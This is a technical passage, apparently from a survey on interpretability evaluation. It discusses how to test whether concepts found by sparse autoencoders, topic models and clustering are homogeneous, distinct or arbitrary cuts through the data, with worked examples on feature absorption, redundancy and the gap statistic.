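A tester can check whether regions were grouped because of their background by changing the surroundings and keeping each region unchanged. Suppose a concept's top examples all show volleyball players on a beach. The tester makes four versions of each photo and records the concept's activation for each version. The table shows the expected results for three possible meanings of the concept.

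| Version | Meaning is "player" | Meaning is "beach" | Meaning is "player on a beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player on the beach | High | High | High |
| Player on plain grey | High | Low | Low |
| Player in a sports hall | High | Low | Low |
| Beach without the player | Low | High | Low |

People should judge the same versions separately from the network, because a person may recognise a player on a grey background even if the network doesn't respond. A concept based on the background may still be uniform. For example, the regions may all mean "beach", in which case the mistake would be to label the concept "volleyball player".

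*ConceptScope* (2025) uses the simplest version of this control to name concepts. It masks everything outside the active region in the top five images and asks two multimodal models, which take images and text, to name what the visible parts share. Comparing their answers shows whether the name is stable across models. However, the outline of the visible region can still reveal the object.

The C²-score of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applies the idea behind MonoSemanticity to image regions. It averages the DINOv2 embeddings of a region's pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the activation, and compares these averages across images. It then subtracts the result for randomly marked regions. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the original network's units. However, DINOv2 processes the whole photo before the method selects the region, so the region's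 embedding can contain information about its surroundings.

Masking the photo first would remove that information, but photos with large grey areas are unlike those the network learned from, so an activation may fall just because the input is strange. Graziani and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiments with hidden image parts. Pasting the region into another real photo is less unnatural, though visible edges can have a similar effect. As a control, the tester can cut the region out and paste it back into its original photo, which adds the edges without changing the background.

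Editing the region while keeping the background avoids most of these problems. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pairs of photos that differ in one labelled property. In one set, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while its pose and surroundings stay the same. In the other, an object such as an umbrella disappears from a scene. An automatic classifier and human reviewers checked the edits.

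The team first finds the latents that best match each property in ordinary photos, then measures how they respond to the edits:

TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is the average change, over all pairs, in whether at least one matching latent is active. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2. A latent that responds to the reeds where spotted birds often sit would match the label "spotted" in ordinary photos but add nothing to this score.

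For one common type of sparse autoencoder trained on the bird photos, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the additional matches must therefore have depended on something other than the labelled property. The test can't show that a latent has only one meaning, because a latent that responds to both spotted breasts and pebbles would still react correctly to every edited bird. Someone has to look at a random sample of the other regions that activate the latent to find the pebbles.

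## Are two concepts different from each other?

A concept can have one clear meaning and still repeat the meaning of another concept. Suppose an algorithm returns ten concepts, each made up of complaints about batteries that drain fast. Each concept passes every test of homogeneity: readers see one theme, judges can spot an inserted excerpt about frying pans, and the description "fast battery drain" predicts new members. Yet the algorithm has found only one meaning, and removing one of the ten concepts from a model to get rid of that meaning would leave the other nine in place.

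Zhang and Wang point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) that having a single meaning is a property of one latent, whereas redundancy is a property of pairs. A dictionary of 10,000 latents contains about 50 million pairs, so people can't compare them all. Testers either summarise the overlap in one number or calculate which pairs are worth reading.

### Counting shared words

For topic models, the usual summary is topic diversity. It divides the number of different words in all the topics' lists of top words by the total length of the lists:

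TD = |U| / (K × N)

K is the number of topics, N is the number of top words per topic, and U is the set of different words across all topics. If three topics of four words each contain 10 different words in total, their diversity is 10/12, or 0.83. The score is 1 if no two topics share a word.

The same score can describe very different situations, as in these two invented sets:

| Set | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Diversity |
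|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-duplicates | battery, drain, fast, hours | battery, drain, phone, quickly | parcel, late, courier, box | 0.83 |
| Three related topics | battery, drain, hours, phone | battery, charger, cable, port | phone, screen, glass, crack | 0.83 |

*Improving Neural Topic Models using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) criticises overlap measures because they count repeated words but ignore how the repeats are spread across topics. The paper also argues that some repeats are justified. In its example, "parent" is prominent in one topic about parents looking after children and in another about children looking after their parents. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) proposes counting repeated pairs of words instead. This measure distinguishes the two sets in the table, because the near-duplicates share the pair "battery" and "drain", while no pair occurs twice in the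 other set.

Diversity also depends on the number of topics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) reports diversity scores for several models with 20 words per topic and a vocabulary of 5,000 words. With 500 topics, the lists have 10,000 places to fill, so diversity can't exceed 0.5. One model, DecTM, scored 0.784 with 50 topics and 0.284 with 500. The paper calls such a drop mathematically inevitable and warns against comparing scores across different numbers of topics. But vocabulary size can't be the only cause, because it limits the score only above 250 topics, and DecTM had already dropped to 0.620 at 100.

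A single duplicate barely changes the diversity score of a large set. If 50 topics of ten words each share no words, except that one topic is an exact copy of another, the score is 490/500, or 0.98. The score can also be high when two topics mean the same thing in different words, such as "fast battery drain" and "rapid battery depletion".

### Asking a language model

A language model can recognise duplicate concepts that use different words. Sun and colleagues used one to count how many of a method's concepts were unique. On the Twitter news data, Concept-Shap produced 20 concepts, of which 16 had a clear meaning but only 6 were unique. People found intruders in Concept-Shap's concepts as often as in COCKATIEL's, so the intruder test did not reveal the redundancy.

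ECO-Concept's training objective includes a term that pushes different concepts apart. When Sun and colleagues left this term out, the number of unique concepts for restaurant reviews fell from 12 to 6 out of 20, while the number with a clear meaning fell only from 11 to 10. But unique concepts don't always have a clear meaning. COCKATIEL's concepts for beer reviews included 12 unique ones and only 11 with a clear meaning.

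Tan and D'Souza (2025), in *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, had language models rate how distinct the themes of two topics are, given a list of words for each. Ratings run from 1 for partial overlap to 3 for highly distinct, and the final score is the average over all pairs. The scores depend heavily on which language model is used. For the same topics, averages lay between 1.4 and 1.9 with a Mistral model and between 2.7 and 2.9 with a Llama model. The ranking of topic models also changed. On abstracts about agriculture with 50 topics, LDA, the classical model, ranked first of four with Mistral and last with Llama.

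Tan and D'Souza also tested whether the judges could recognise duplicates, by adding a word with the same meaning as one already in a topic's list and asking the judge to find the match. Success ranged from 29% for Mistral on the agricultural topics to 84% for a Qwen model on newsgroup posts. Although the test concerns words within a topic, a judge that misses most duplicate words is a poor choice for finding duplicate topics.

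Averaging over all pairs can also hide duplicate topics, even with a perfect judge. Suppose 50 topics cover only 25 themes, each appearing twice. Only 25 of the 1,225 pairs are then duplicates. If the judge gives these a 1 and all the others a 3, the average is 2.96, higher than any average in the study, although half of the topics are redundant. It would be better to pair each topic with the one most similar to it and report how many of those pairs are duplicates.

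### Topic Word Mixing

In Topic Word Mixing, a human test designed by Prouteau and colleagues, people see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the sets contain the top eight words of a single topic. The other half combine the top four words from each of two topics, chosen from the most similar pairs in the model. To find these pairs, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each topic's top 50 words and compared the averages by cosine similarity.

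Four of the eight words are in bold. In a mixed set, the bold words all come from the same topic, while in a single-topic set they are chosen at random. Annotators therefore only have to decide whether the bold and plain words belong to different topics, without working out a possible grouping themselves.

The study compared six topic models on 16,917 articles about the philosophy of science, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Five philosophy students each judged 467 sets. They agreed 77.1% of the time, but kappa was 0.270, compared with 0.688 for the word intrusion test on the same models. These two figures imply that the students would have agreed about 69% of the time by chance. That would happen if they gave one of the two answers about 80% of the time, although each answer was correct for half of the sets. Prouteau and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the difficulty of telling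 such similar topics apart.

Top2Vec, a model that clusters document embeddings, had the highest F1 score, 0.800. An embedding-based variant of the clustering method CFMF came next with 0.746, and the other four models scored lower, with little difference between them. Top2Vec also had nearly perfect topic diversity, between 0.98 and 1.00. But it came last on word intrusion, where annotators were right 69% of the time, compared with 90% for BERTopic. BERTopic's diversity was among the lowest, at 0.66 to 0.79. A model can thus do well on distinctness and badly on coherence, or the reverse.

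Prouteau and colleagues conclude that word mixing seems to track diversity reasonably well, but much of this agreement comes from Top2Vec. The embedding variant of CFMF had lower diversity than the ordinary version (0.73 against 0.81 with 50 topics), yet people found its topics easier to tell apart. The study covers six models and its confidence intervals are wide, so it can't establish how closely the two measures agree.

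A wrong answer can also arise because a single topic covers unrelated subjects. If a topic's eight words are half about tennis and half about tax law, a sensible annotator will answer "two", and the test will count this as an error. It helps to report errors separately for sets drawn from one topic and sets drawn from two, because errors on one-topic sets suggest that the topic lacks a common theme, while errors on two-topic sets suggest that the topics overlap. The test would also work with excerpts, for example four from each of two neighbouring concepts. The image study by Laina and colleagues similarly took its hard negatives from the nearest group.

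### Same direction or same excerpts?

For sparse autoencoders, researchers can compare latents without word lists or judges. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set out two ways in which latents j and k can match:

direction similarity = dⱼ · dₖ  
co-activation = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

Here dⱼ is the unit-length direction of latent j, hⱼ is its activation, and E is the average over inputs. Direction similarity is the cosine between the vectors the two latents add to the reconstruction. Co-activation is 0 if the latents are never active on the same input and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

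Suvorikova and colleagues prove that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even when the latents reconstruct the embeddings perfectly. The table applies their proof to four inputs.

| Case | Activations of latent 1 | Activations of latent 2 | Direction similarity | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, divided by strength | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Two directions that always occur together | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 |

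In the upper row, all four embeddings point the same way and differ only in length. One latent covers the embeddings with lengths up to 2, and the other covers the longer ones, much like separate concepts for mild and strong complaints. In the lower row, every embedding contains equal amounts of two perpendicular directions. The two latents represent different directions but have exactly the same excerpts, so no test that relies on excerpts can distinguish them.

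Zhang and Wang found a real pair of latents close to the upper row, in an SAE trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One latent responds to "the", and the other to possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a similarity of 0.74. In the sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. To compare their effects, Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's internal activity at positions where neither latent was active. Both additions made the word "aim" more likely in most of the 18 prompts tested.

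In feature sharding, several latents have nearly the same direction, but each responds in a different context. Whether they count as one concept depends on the purpose of the comparison, so neither direction nor context is enough to decide. If the purpose is to learn what a latent does to the model's output, "the" and "whose" may be two parts of one concept. Someone grouping excerpts by meaning has good reason to keep them apart, since one is a definite article and the other is a possessive.

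Direction is still the usual basis for finding duplicates, because it requires no text. A training method in *C²R* (2026) penalises each latent in proportion to the squared cosine between its direction and that of its nearest neighbour. If the latents for "the" and "whose" were nearest neighbours, they would receive 55% of the full penalty despite sharing almost no excerpts. Across many SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that about 21.5% of pairs with similar directions were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent's positions lay largely within the other's. They also found a correlation of 0.42 between the similarity of two latents' directions and the similarity of their written descriptions. Direction is therefore useful for finding possible duplicates, but it is weak evidence that two latents mean the same thing.

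The number of latents counted as duplicates depends on the threshold. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) counts latents whose closest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.9, while Zhang and Wang mainly use 0.7. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found between 10 and 100 latents above 0.97 in some SAEs, but extremely similar latents did not make up a very large share overall. The share was larger in an SAE for an image model.

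Redundancy also varies across latents. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many near-parallel partners as active latents overall. A uniform sample from the dictionary can therefore understate redundancy among the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction.

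### When one concept lies inside another

Co-activation is easy to misread when one concept is a subset of another. Suvorikova and colleagues measure a latent's size by its energy, the average of its squared activation. Suppose that latent j has energy m, and that latent k is active on only some of j's inputs, with the same values there, and holds a quarter of j's energy. Then hⱼhₖ equals hₖ² on every input, and

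co-activation = (m/4) / √(m × m/4) = (1/4) / (1/2) = 0.5

In general, the score is the square root of the share of energy. For example, suppose j has an activation of 2 on four excerpts about batteries, and k has an activation of 2 on only one of them. The score is 0.5, and a reader can't tell from it that all of k's excerpts also belong to j.

Two latents of equal size that share half of their excerpts can also score 0.5. If each has an activation of 2 on two excerpts and they share one of those excerpts, co-activation is 4/8. To tell partial overlap from containment, a tester needs both the share of j's energy that falls on inputs where k is active and the share of k's energy that falls on inputs where j is active. These are 25% and 100% in the battery example, and both are 50% in the partial overlap example.

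Suvorikova and colleagues report a similar asymmetry for two latents from separately trained SAEs, both with "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. Their method matches whole dictionaries and can divide one latent's energy among several counterparts. It assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. They warn that such fractions don't by themselves establish that two latents mean the same thing.

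### Merging duplicates at scale

Once a tester has found duplicates, the obvious remedy is to merge them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this for a library of concepts that they used to train a language model. A language model had tagged 44 million pieces of text, and the team clustered about 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups. After they removed the incoherent groups and had a language model name the rest, 62,000 labelled concepts remained. They then merged these as follows:

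1. Embed each concept's name and one-sentence description.
2. Link each concept to those of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a cosine of at least 0.95.
3. Divide the resulting network into communities, which are groups with many links among their members.
4. Have a language model write one new name and description for each community.
5. Repeat the process with lower thresholds of 0.90 and 0.85.

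The first pass reduced the library to about 39,000 concepts, and the final version has about 33,700, or 46% fewer than at the start.

The procedure compares names and descriptions but not the underlying texts, so it can miss differences between concepts with similar names. For example, one concept called "fast battery drain" might contain reviews of phones and another might contain reviews of remote controls, which Amazon's system keeps apart. The community step can also group two concepts that have little in common because both are close to a third.

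An LLM judge later rated how well the merged concepts fitted their texts, and the average was 3.50 on a five-point scale, close to the 3.62 for the original tags. But a merged concept with a broad name such as "battery problems" would also fit all its texts, so the procedure may still have merged too much.

A human study by the same team suggests that similar names aren't interchangeable. Participants saw words typical of a concept's texts and rated how well several names fitted them, again from 1 to 5. The concept's own name scored 3.98 on average, while the name of another concept with a nearby embedding scored 2.72. The study covered 34 concepts from the finished library, so it compared only concepts that the procedure had kept separate and doesn't show how many of the merges were wrong.

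Comparing both the names and the members before a merge would catch many of these mistakes.

| Names | Members | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Mostly the same | Duplicates | Merge |
| Similar | Mostly different | Fragments of one meaning, or names that are too broad | Read both sets and try a mixing test |
| Different | Mostly the same | Two names for one meaning, or two meanings that occur together | Look for excerpts that have only one of the meanings |
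| Different | Mostly different | Separate concepts | Keep both |

The merged concept also needs to be tested again for homogeneity, because two homogeneous groups can form a mixed one. If a concept with 900 excerpts is merged with one of 100 excerpts about something else, a tenth of the new concept is off-theme, and a small sample can easily miss those excerpts.

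## When is a uniform-looking concept an arbitrary cut through the data?

Take 1,000 reviews that lie evenly on a scale of negativity from 0 (mild disappointment) to 1 (fury). K-means with k = 4 cuts the scale into quarters, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each group looks uniform. Two random reviews from the same group are 0.08 apart on average, compared with 0.33 for two random reviews from the whole collection. The clustering also "explains" most of the variance. The variance of an even spread is proportional to the square of its width, so each quarter has 1/16 of the original variance, and the share explained is

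1 − 1/4² = 15/16, or about 94%

But nothing in the data supports these boundaries. Reviews at 0.249 and 0.251 are practically the same, yet they land in different groups, while reviews at 0.001 and 0.249 share one. With k = 5, new boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 replace all the old ones, and the explained share rises to 96%. In general, the explained share is 1 − 1/k², which rises with every extra group, so a high value doesn't show that any particular number of groups is right.

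*Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out that k-means heavily penalises large distances within a cluster. The ends of a long continuum are far apart, so k-means splits the continuum into separate clusters, whether or not the data has a gap at the split.

### Why distant intruders miss the problem

In an intruder test, a judge might see four reviews from the mildest quarter and one from the angriest. The intruder is easy to find because it is at least 0.5 away from every member. Choosing intruders at random from all the other groups hardly helps, because only one in 15 is within 0.05 of the boundary. The description "mildly negative" would also predict membership well if most non-members were furious.

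To check whether a boundary is arbitrary, a tester can compare excerpts from either side of it. The tester shuffles reviews from 0.20 to 0.25 with reviews from 0.25 to 0.30 and asks judges to sort them into two groups. Perceptive judges may do better than chance even on a continuum, because they can rank the reviews by negativity. The tester therefore repeats the task at a false boundary in the middle of a group, such as 0.125. If judges do equally well at both places, the boundary at 0.25 is arbitrary. They would do much better at 0.25 if it separated, for example, late deliveries from broken products.

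### The gap statistic

The gap statistic compares a clustering with the result of the same procedure on data that have no clusters:

Gap(k) = E[log W*ₖ] − log Wₖ

Wₖ is the sum of squared distances between the excerpts and their cluster centres. W*ₖ is the same sum for artificial data, usually spread evenly over the same range. E is the average over many such datasets. A common rule is to choose the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1 minus an allowance for sampling error.

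The table applies it to the evenly spread reviews and to a second collection, in which half of the reviews lie between 0 and 0.1 and half between 0.9 and 1.

| k | Even spread: variance explained | Even spread: gap | Two separate groups: variance explained | Two separate groups: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% | −0.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 0 | 99.6% | 3.22 |
| 3 | 89% | 0 | 99.7% | 2.88 |
| 4 | 94% | 0 | 99.9% | 3.22 |

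For the even spread, the gap never rises above zero and the rule returns a single cluster. For the other collection, it returns two.

The method can fail when a continuum curves through a larger space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a cycle, and colours and temperatures along other smooth shapes. Suppose that excerpts lie evenly on a ring, and the artificial data fill the square around it. Cutting the ring into k arcs reduces the squared distances roughly in proportion to 1/k², but cutting the filled square into k pieces reduces them only in proportion to 1/k. The gap therefore keeps rising, from about −0.4 with one cluster to −0.1 with four and 1.2 with sixteen. The rise correctly reflects that the data don't fill the square, but a researcher could easily mistake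 it for evidence of sixteen clusters.

### Stability and prediction strength

Another check is to cluster random subsamples of the data and see whether the same groups reappear. For each original group A, the tester finds the most similar new group B and computes |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| using only the excerpts available in both runs, so identical groups score 1.

The even spread can pass this check. There is only one best way to divide it into four, which is into quarters, so any large sample will give nearly the same boundaries. Changing k from 4 to 5 is more revealing. The second quarter runs from 0.25 to 0.5, and its closest match among the five groups runs from 0.2 to 0.4. They overlap by 0.15 and together cover 0.30, so the score is 0.5. In the collection with two separate groups, going from k = 2 to k = 3 splits one group but leaves the other intact.

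Prediction strength also measures repeatability. The tester divides the data into two halves and clusters each half. For each group in the second half, the tester calculates the share of its pairs that the first half's centres would also put together. The lowest share is the score, and a common rule is to accept the largest k that scores at least 0.8. If the boundary is at 0.25 in one half and 0.24 in the other, 4% of the first group falls on the wrong side, which separates about 8% of its pairs and leaves a share of 0.92. An arbitrary boundary can therefore score well above 0.8.

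As Hennig notes in *What are the true clusters?* (2015), stability can mean that clusters persist across new samples, added noise or different clustering algorithms. Researchers who call a concept "stable" should therefore specify what they changed. Stability is also often easier to achieve with a few broad clusters than with many homogeneous ones.

### Why testing the clusters on their own data is circular

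A researcher might try to show that the groups are real by comparing their average negativity. With 250 reviews in each quarter, the first two groups have means of 0.125 and 0.375, each with a standard deviation of 0.072. The means differ by about 39 standard errors, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

But k-means sorted the reviews by negativity, so the groups were bound to differ in it. An ordinary significance test assumes that nobody used the values it compares to form the groups. Clustering half of the reviews and testing the other half doesn't solve this if the tester assigns the second half to the nearest cluster centres, because that assignment uses negativity again. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers, 2023) warns more generally that conclusions can be biased and overconfident when analysts choose a step because of an earlier result, but the theory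 behind the step assumes that they didn't.

One valid approach is to simulate data without clusters, run the same algorithm on them and measure how much the resulting groups differ. Another is to use a significance test that accounts for the algorithm having chosen the groups. A third is to compare the groups on a measurement that played no part in the clustering, such as the star rating that came with each review. A difference in average rating wouldn't be enough, because ratings probably fall steadily as negativity rises, so the averages would differ wherever the boundaries lay. A sudden drop in ratings at 0.25 would be evidence for that boundary.

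### Do true clusters exist?

Hennig argues that the true clusters depend on the aim of the clustering. Researchers with a realist aim want to discover a division that exists independently of their analysis, such as the division of organisms into species. With a constructive aim, they want a useful division whether or not the groups are really separate, as a company might when it divides its market into segments.

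The aim of a clustering determines which properties matter, and these properties can conflict. If a website shows one picture to represent each group of images, every image should resemble its group's centre, but the groups don't need gaps between them. Members of one species can differ greatly in size and location, so Hennig considers k-means unsuitable for finding species. In a well-known illustration, a wide ring of points surrounds a ball of points. People who care about separation will see two clusters. But the ring is a poor cluster for anyone who wants members to be similar, because the largest distances in the data are between points on opposite sides of it.

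More data can't fully settle the matter. Hennig cites a mathematical result that for any distribution with a given number of peaks, there are others with arbitrarily many more peaks that no amount of data can distinguish from it. Data can therefore give evidence of at least two peaks but can't show that there are only two.

Some clusterings are still better than others. Hennig asks researchers to state their requirements, which others can then check. In concept discovery, the quarters may meet a constructive claim such as "these four levels of negativity are convenient for our staff". But the evenly spread reviews don't support the realist claim that the model divides negative reviews into four kinds.

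### How sparse autoencoders cut a continuum

SAE training can favour cutting a continuum into pieces because it penalises the sum of activations. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* trained small SAEs on points from a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered its own arc, and the narrower arcs slightly lowered the total loss.

This happens because, on a circle of radius one, two perpendicular latents need activations that add up to 1.41 to rebuild the point halfway between them, while a latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1. Averaged over the circle, the smallest sum that rebuilds each point exactly is 1.27 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with 8, and 1.01 with 24. Adding more latents keeps lowering this average, but soon only by tiny amounts, and the latents that an SAE uses for finer arcs aren't available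 for rarer concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, using five SAE designs. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents for the final digit, which activate once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Each latent for the days of the week covered its own part of the cycle. The SAEs also needed many more latents to reconstruct a continuum than it had dimensions, and the latents partly overlapped.

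A latent that covers one stretch of a scale can look uniform to a reader. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the structure is visible only across the whole set of latents, and that a reader who inspects one alone may misinterpret it. They looked for such sets by checking which latents tend to activate together and which tend not to. This recovered the sets for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But they call the method unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

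### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found that one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured shapes to explain why a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an incentive to learn combinations of concepts. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction. The larger SAE then has a very uniform latent for blue squares, but no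 latent for blue.

Some splits are easy to detect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with "L". They trained a classifier to recognise the letter from a single latent, then added a second latent and counted a split if F1 rose by more than 0.03. They don't consider this kind of split a problem in itself, because both halves are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful.

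### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It activates on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the embedding of "short" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, s for "starts with S" and t for the rest of the word's meaning.

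| Arrangement | Activation of "starts with S" | Direction of the "short" latent | Activation of "short" | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate meanings | 1 | t | 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | (s + t)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both arrangements rebuild the embedding exactly, but absorption has a lower penalty. Absorption works because "short" always begins with S, so the narrower latent can safely include the general direction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial dataset with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside another present in 25%, the latent for the more common feature stopped responding whenever both were present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have detected.

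The language model still has the missing information. The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" direction out of it.

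### Finding the gaps with a probe

Top examples stay clean because absorption removes members without adding wrong ones. Every example of the "starts with S" latent may begin with S, so a reader has no reason to check whether "short" is missing. Absorption also barely changes description scores. Suppose 80 of 1,000 tokens begin with S and the latent activates on 64 of them. A judge given the description "starts with S" will accept all 64 members, and will wrongly accept the 16 S tokens that the latent misses. Those 16 are a small share of the 936 non-members, so balanced accuracy is still 99%, although the latent misses a fifth of the S tokens.

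A probe can find the missing tokens. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's embeddings with labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues used one for each letter:

1. Train the probe to recognise the first letter of a token.
2. Find the latent that best tracks the letter, or several latents if it has split.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive.
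4. Estimate how much each of the other active latents contributes to the model's ability to name the letter.
5. Count a case of absorption if one latent contributes far more than the rest and points partly in the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Rates were higher in SAEs with more latents and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once. Making an SAE less sparse reduces the number of tokens its latents miss, but it isn't a simple solution because the latents also activate on more wrong tokens.

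This rate probably understates the problem because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed meaning or the main latent is only weakly active. It also misses absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the letter to a later position in the text. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, avoids this layer limit by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, without removing anything from the model (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*).

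The greater limitation is that a probe needs labels. First letters can be labelled from spelling alone, but sarcasm and late deliveries can't. Once a concept has a written description, a language model could label a sample of excerpts, and the tester could train a probe on those. Someone would then have to read the excerpts in the apparent gaps, because a wrong label or an overly broad description can make a gap appear where there is none.

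### Different runs, different concepts

If the concepts reflect divisions that the model itself makes, repeated SAE training should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the latents of two SAEs into the most similar pairs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

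The two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of them. The two for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of activations. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty had found over 90% of latents in both runs.

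Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A good description score therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same concept.

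Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different runs may cut the same continuum in different places. This is plausible for years or temperatures but less convincing for country names in court citations. Perhaps a model has far more rare concepts than an SAE has latents, so each run finds a different, incomplete selection of real concepts. Barez and colleagues note that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent across runs than single latents, and recommend reporting both stability across random starts and reconstruction error.

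### Is there a right dictionary size?

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, and each doubling of the number of latents lowered it by 6% to 18%. The improvement didn't stop at any size tested, just as the share of variance explained by k-means keeps rising as clusters are added.

The researchers then added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. One responded to "make sure", and its closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Others made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed similar latents from the smaller SAE, because both represented the same information. Larger dictionaries therefore add new concepts and also divide or combine old ones.

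Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a large SAE are basic units by training a second SAE on the directions of its 49,152 latents. The second SAE divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with "E". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes the latents.

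"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic concepts, and that researchers should choose the size to suit their task. This is strong evidence against treating one SAE's latents as the model's definitive list of concepts, but weaker evidence that the excerpts grouped under any single latent differ in meaning. Excerpts about Einstein share a meaning even if the latent's direction has several parts.

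### Hierarchical autoencoders

Some newer SAEs are designed to represent both general and specific concepts. Matryoshka SAEs (2025) must reconstruct the embedding at several levels, which encourages some latents to stay general while others become specific. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by assigning specific latents to general parents. A child can activate only if its parent is also active, so it can't suppress its assigned parent.

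Cao and colleagues tested these designs on GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 latents. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs performed similarly on splitting and absorption, and both did better than an ordinary SAE that keeps a fixed number of activations. Another hierarchical design, which selects latents one after another, did worse than the ordinary SAE on both measures, although it had the best reconstruction.

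A child latent that is active only when its parent is active doesn't necessarily have a related meaning. One latent responded mainly to time expressions such as "today" and "morning" but also weakly to "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties looked like its child by activation alone. Cao and colleagues also require that the parent's and child's directions both help to represent the child's meaning, as measured by a probe. Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did, but some assigned pairs still failed, and Tree SAEs had more latents that never activated.

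Arranging concepts in a hierarchy doesn't make an arbitrary boundary meaningful either. If a parent concept covers negative reviews and its four children each cover a quarter of the score range, the parent preserves the general concept, but reviews scoring 0.249 and 0.251 still go to different children.

### When a split is informative

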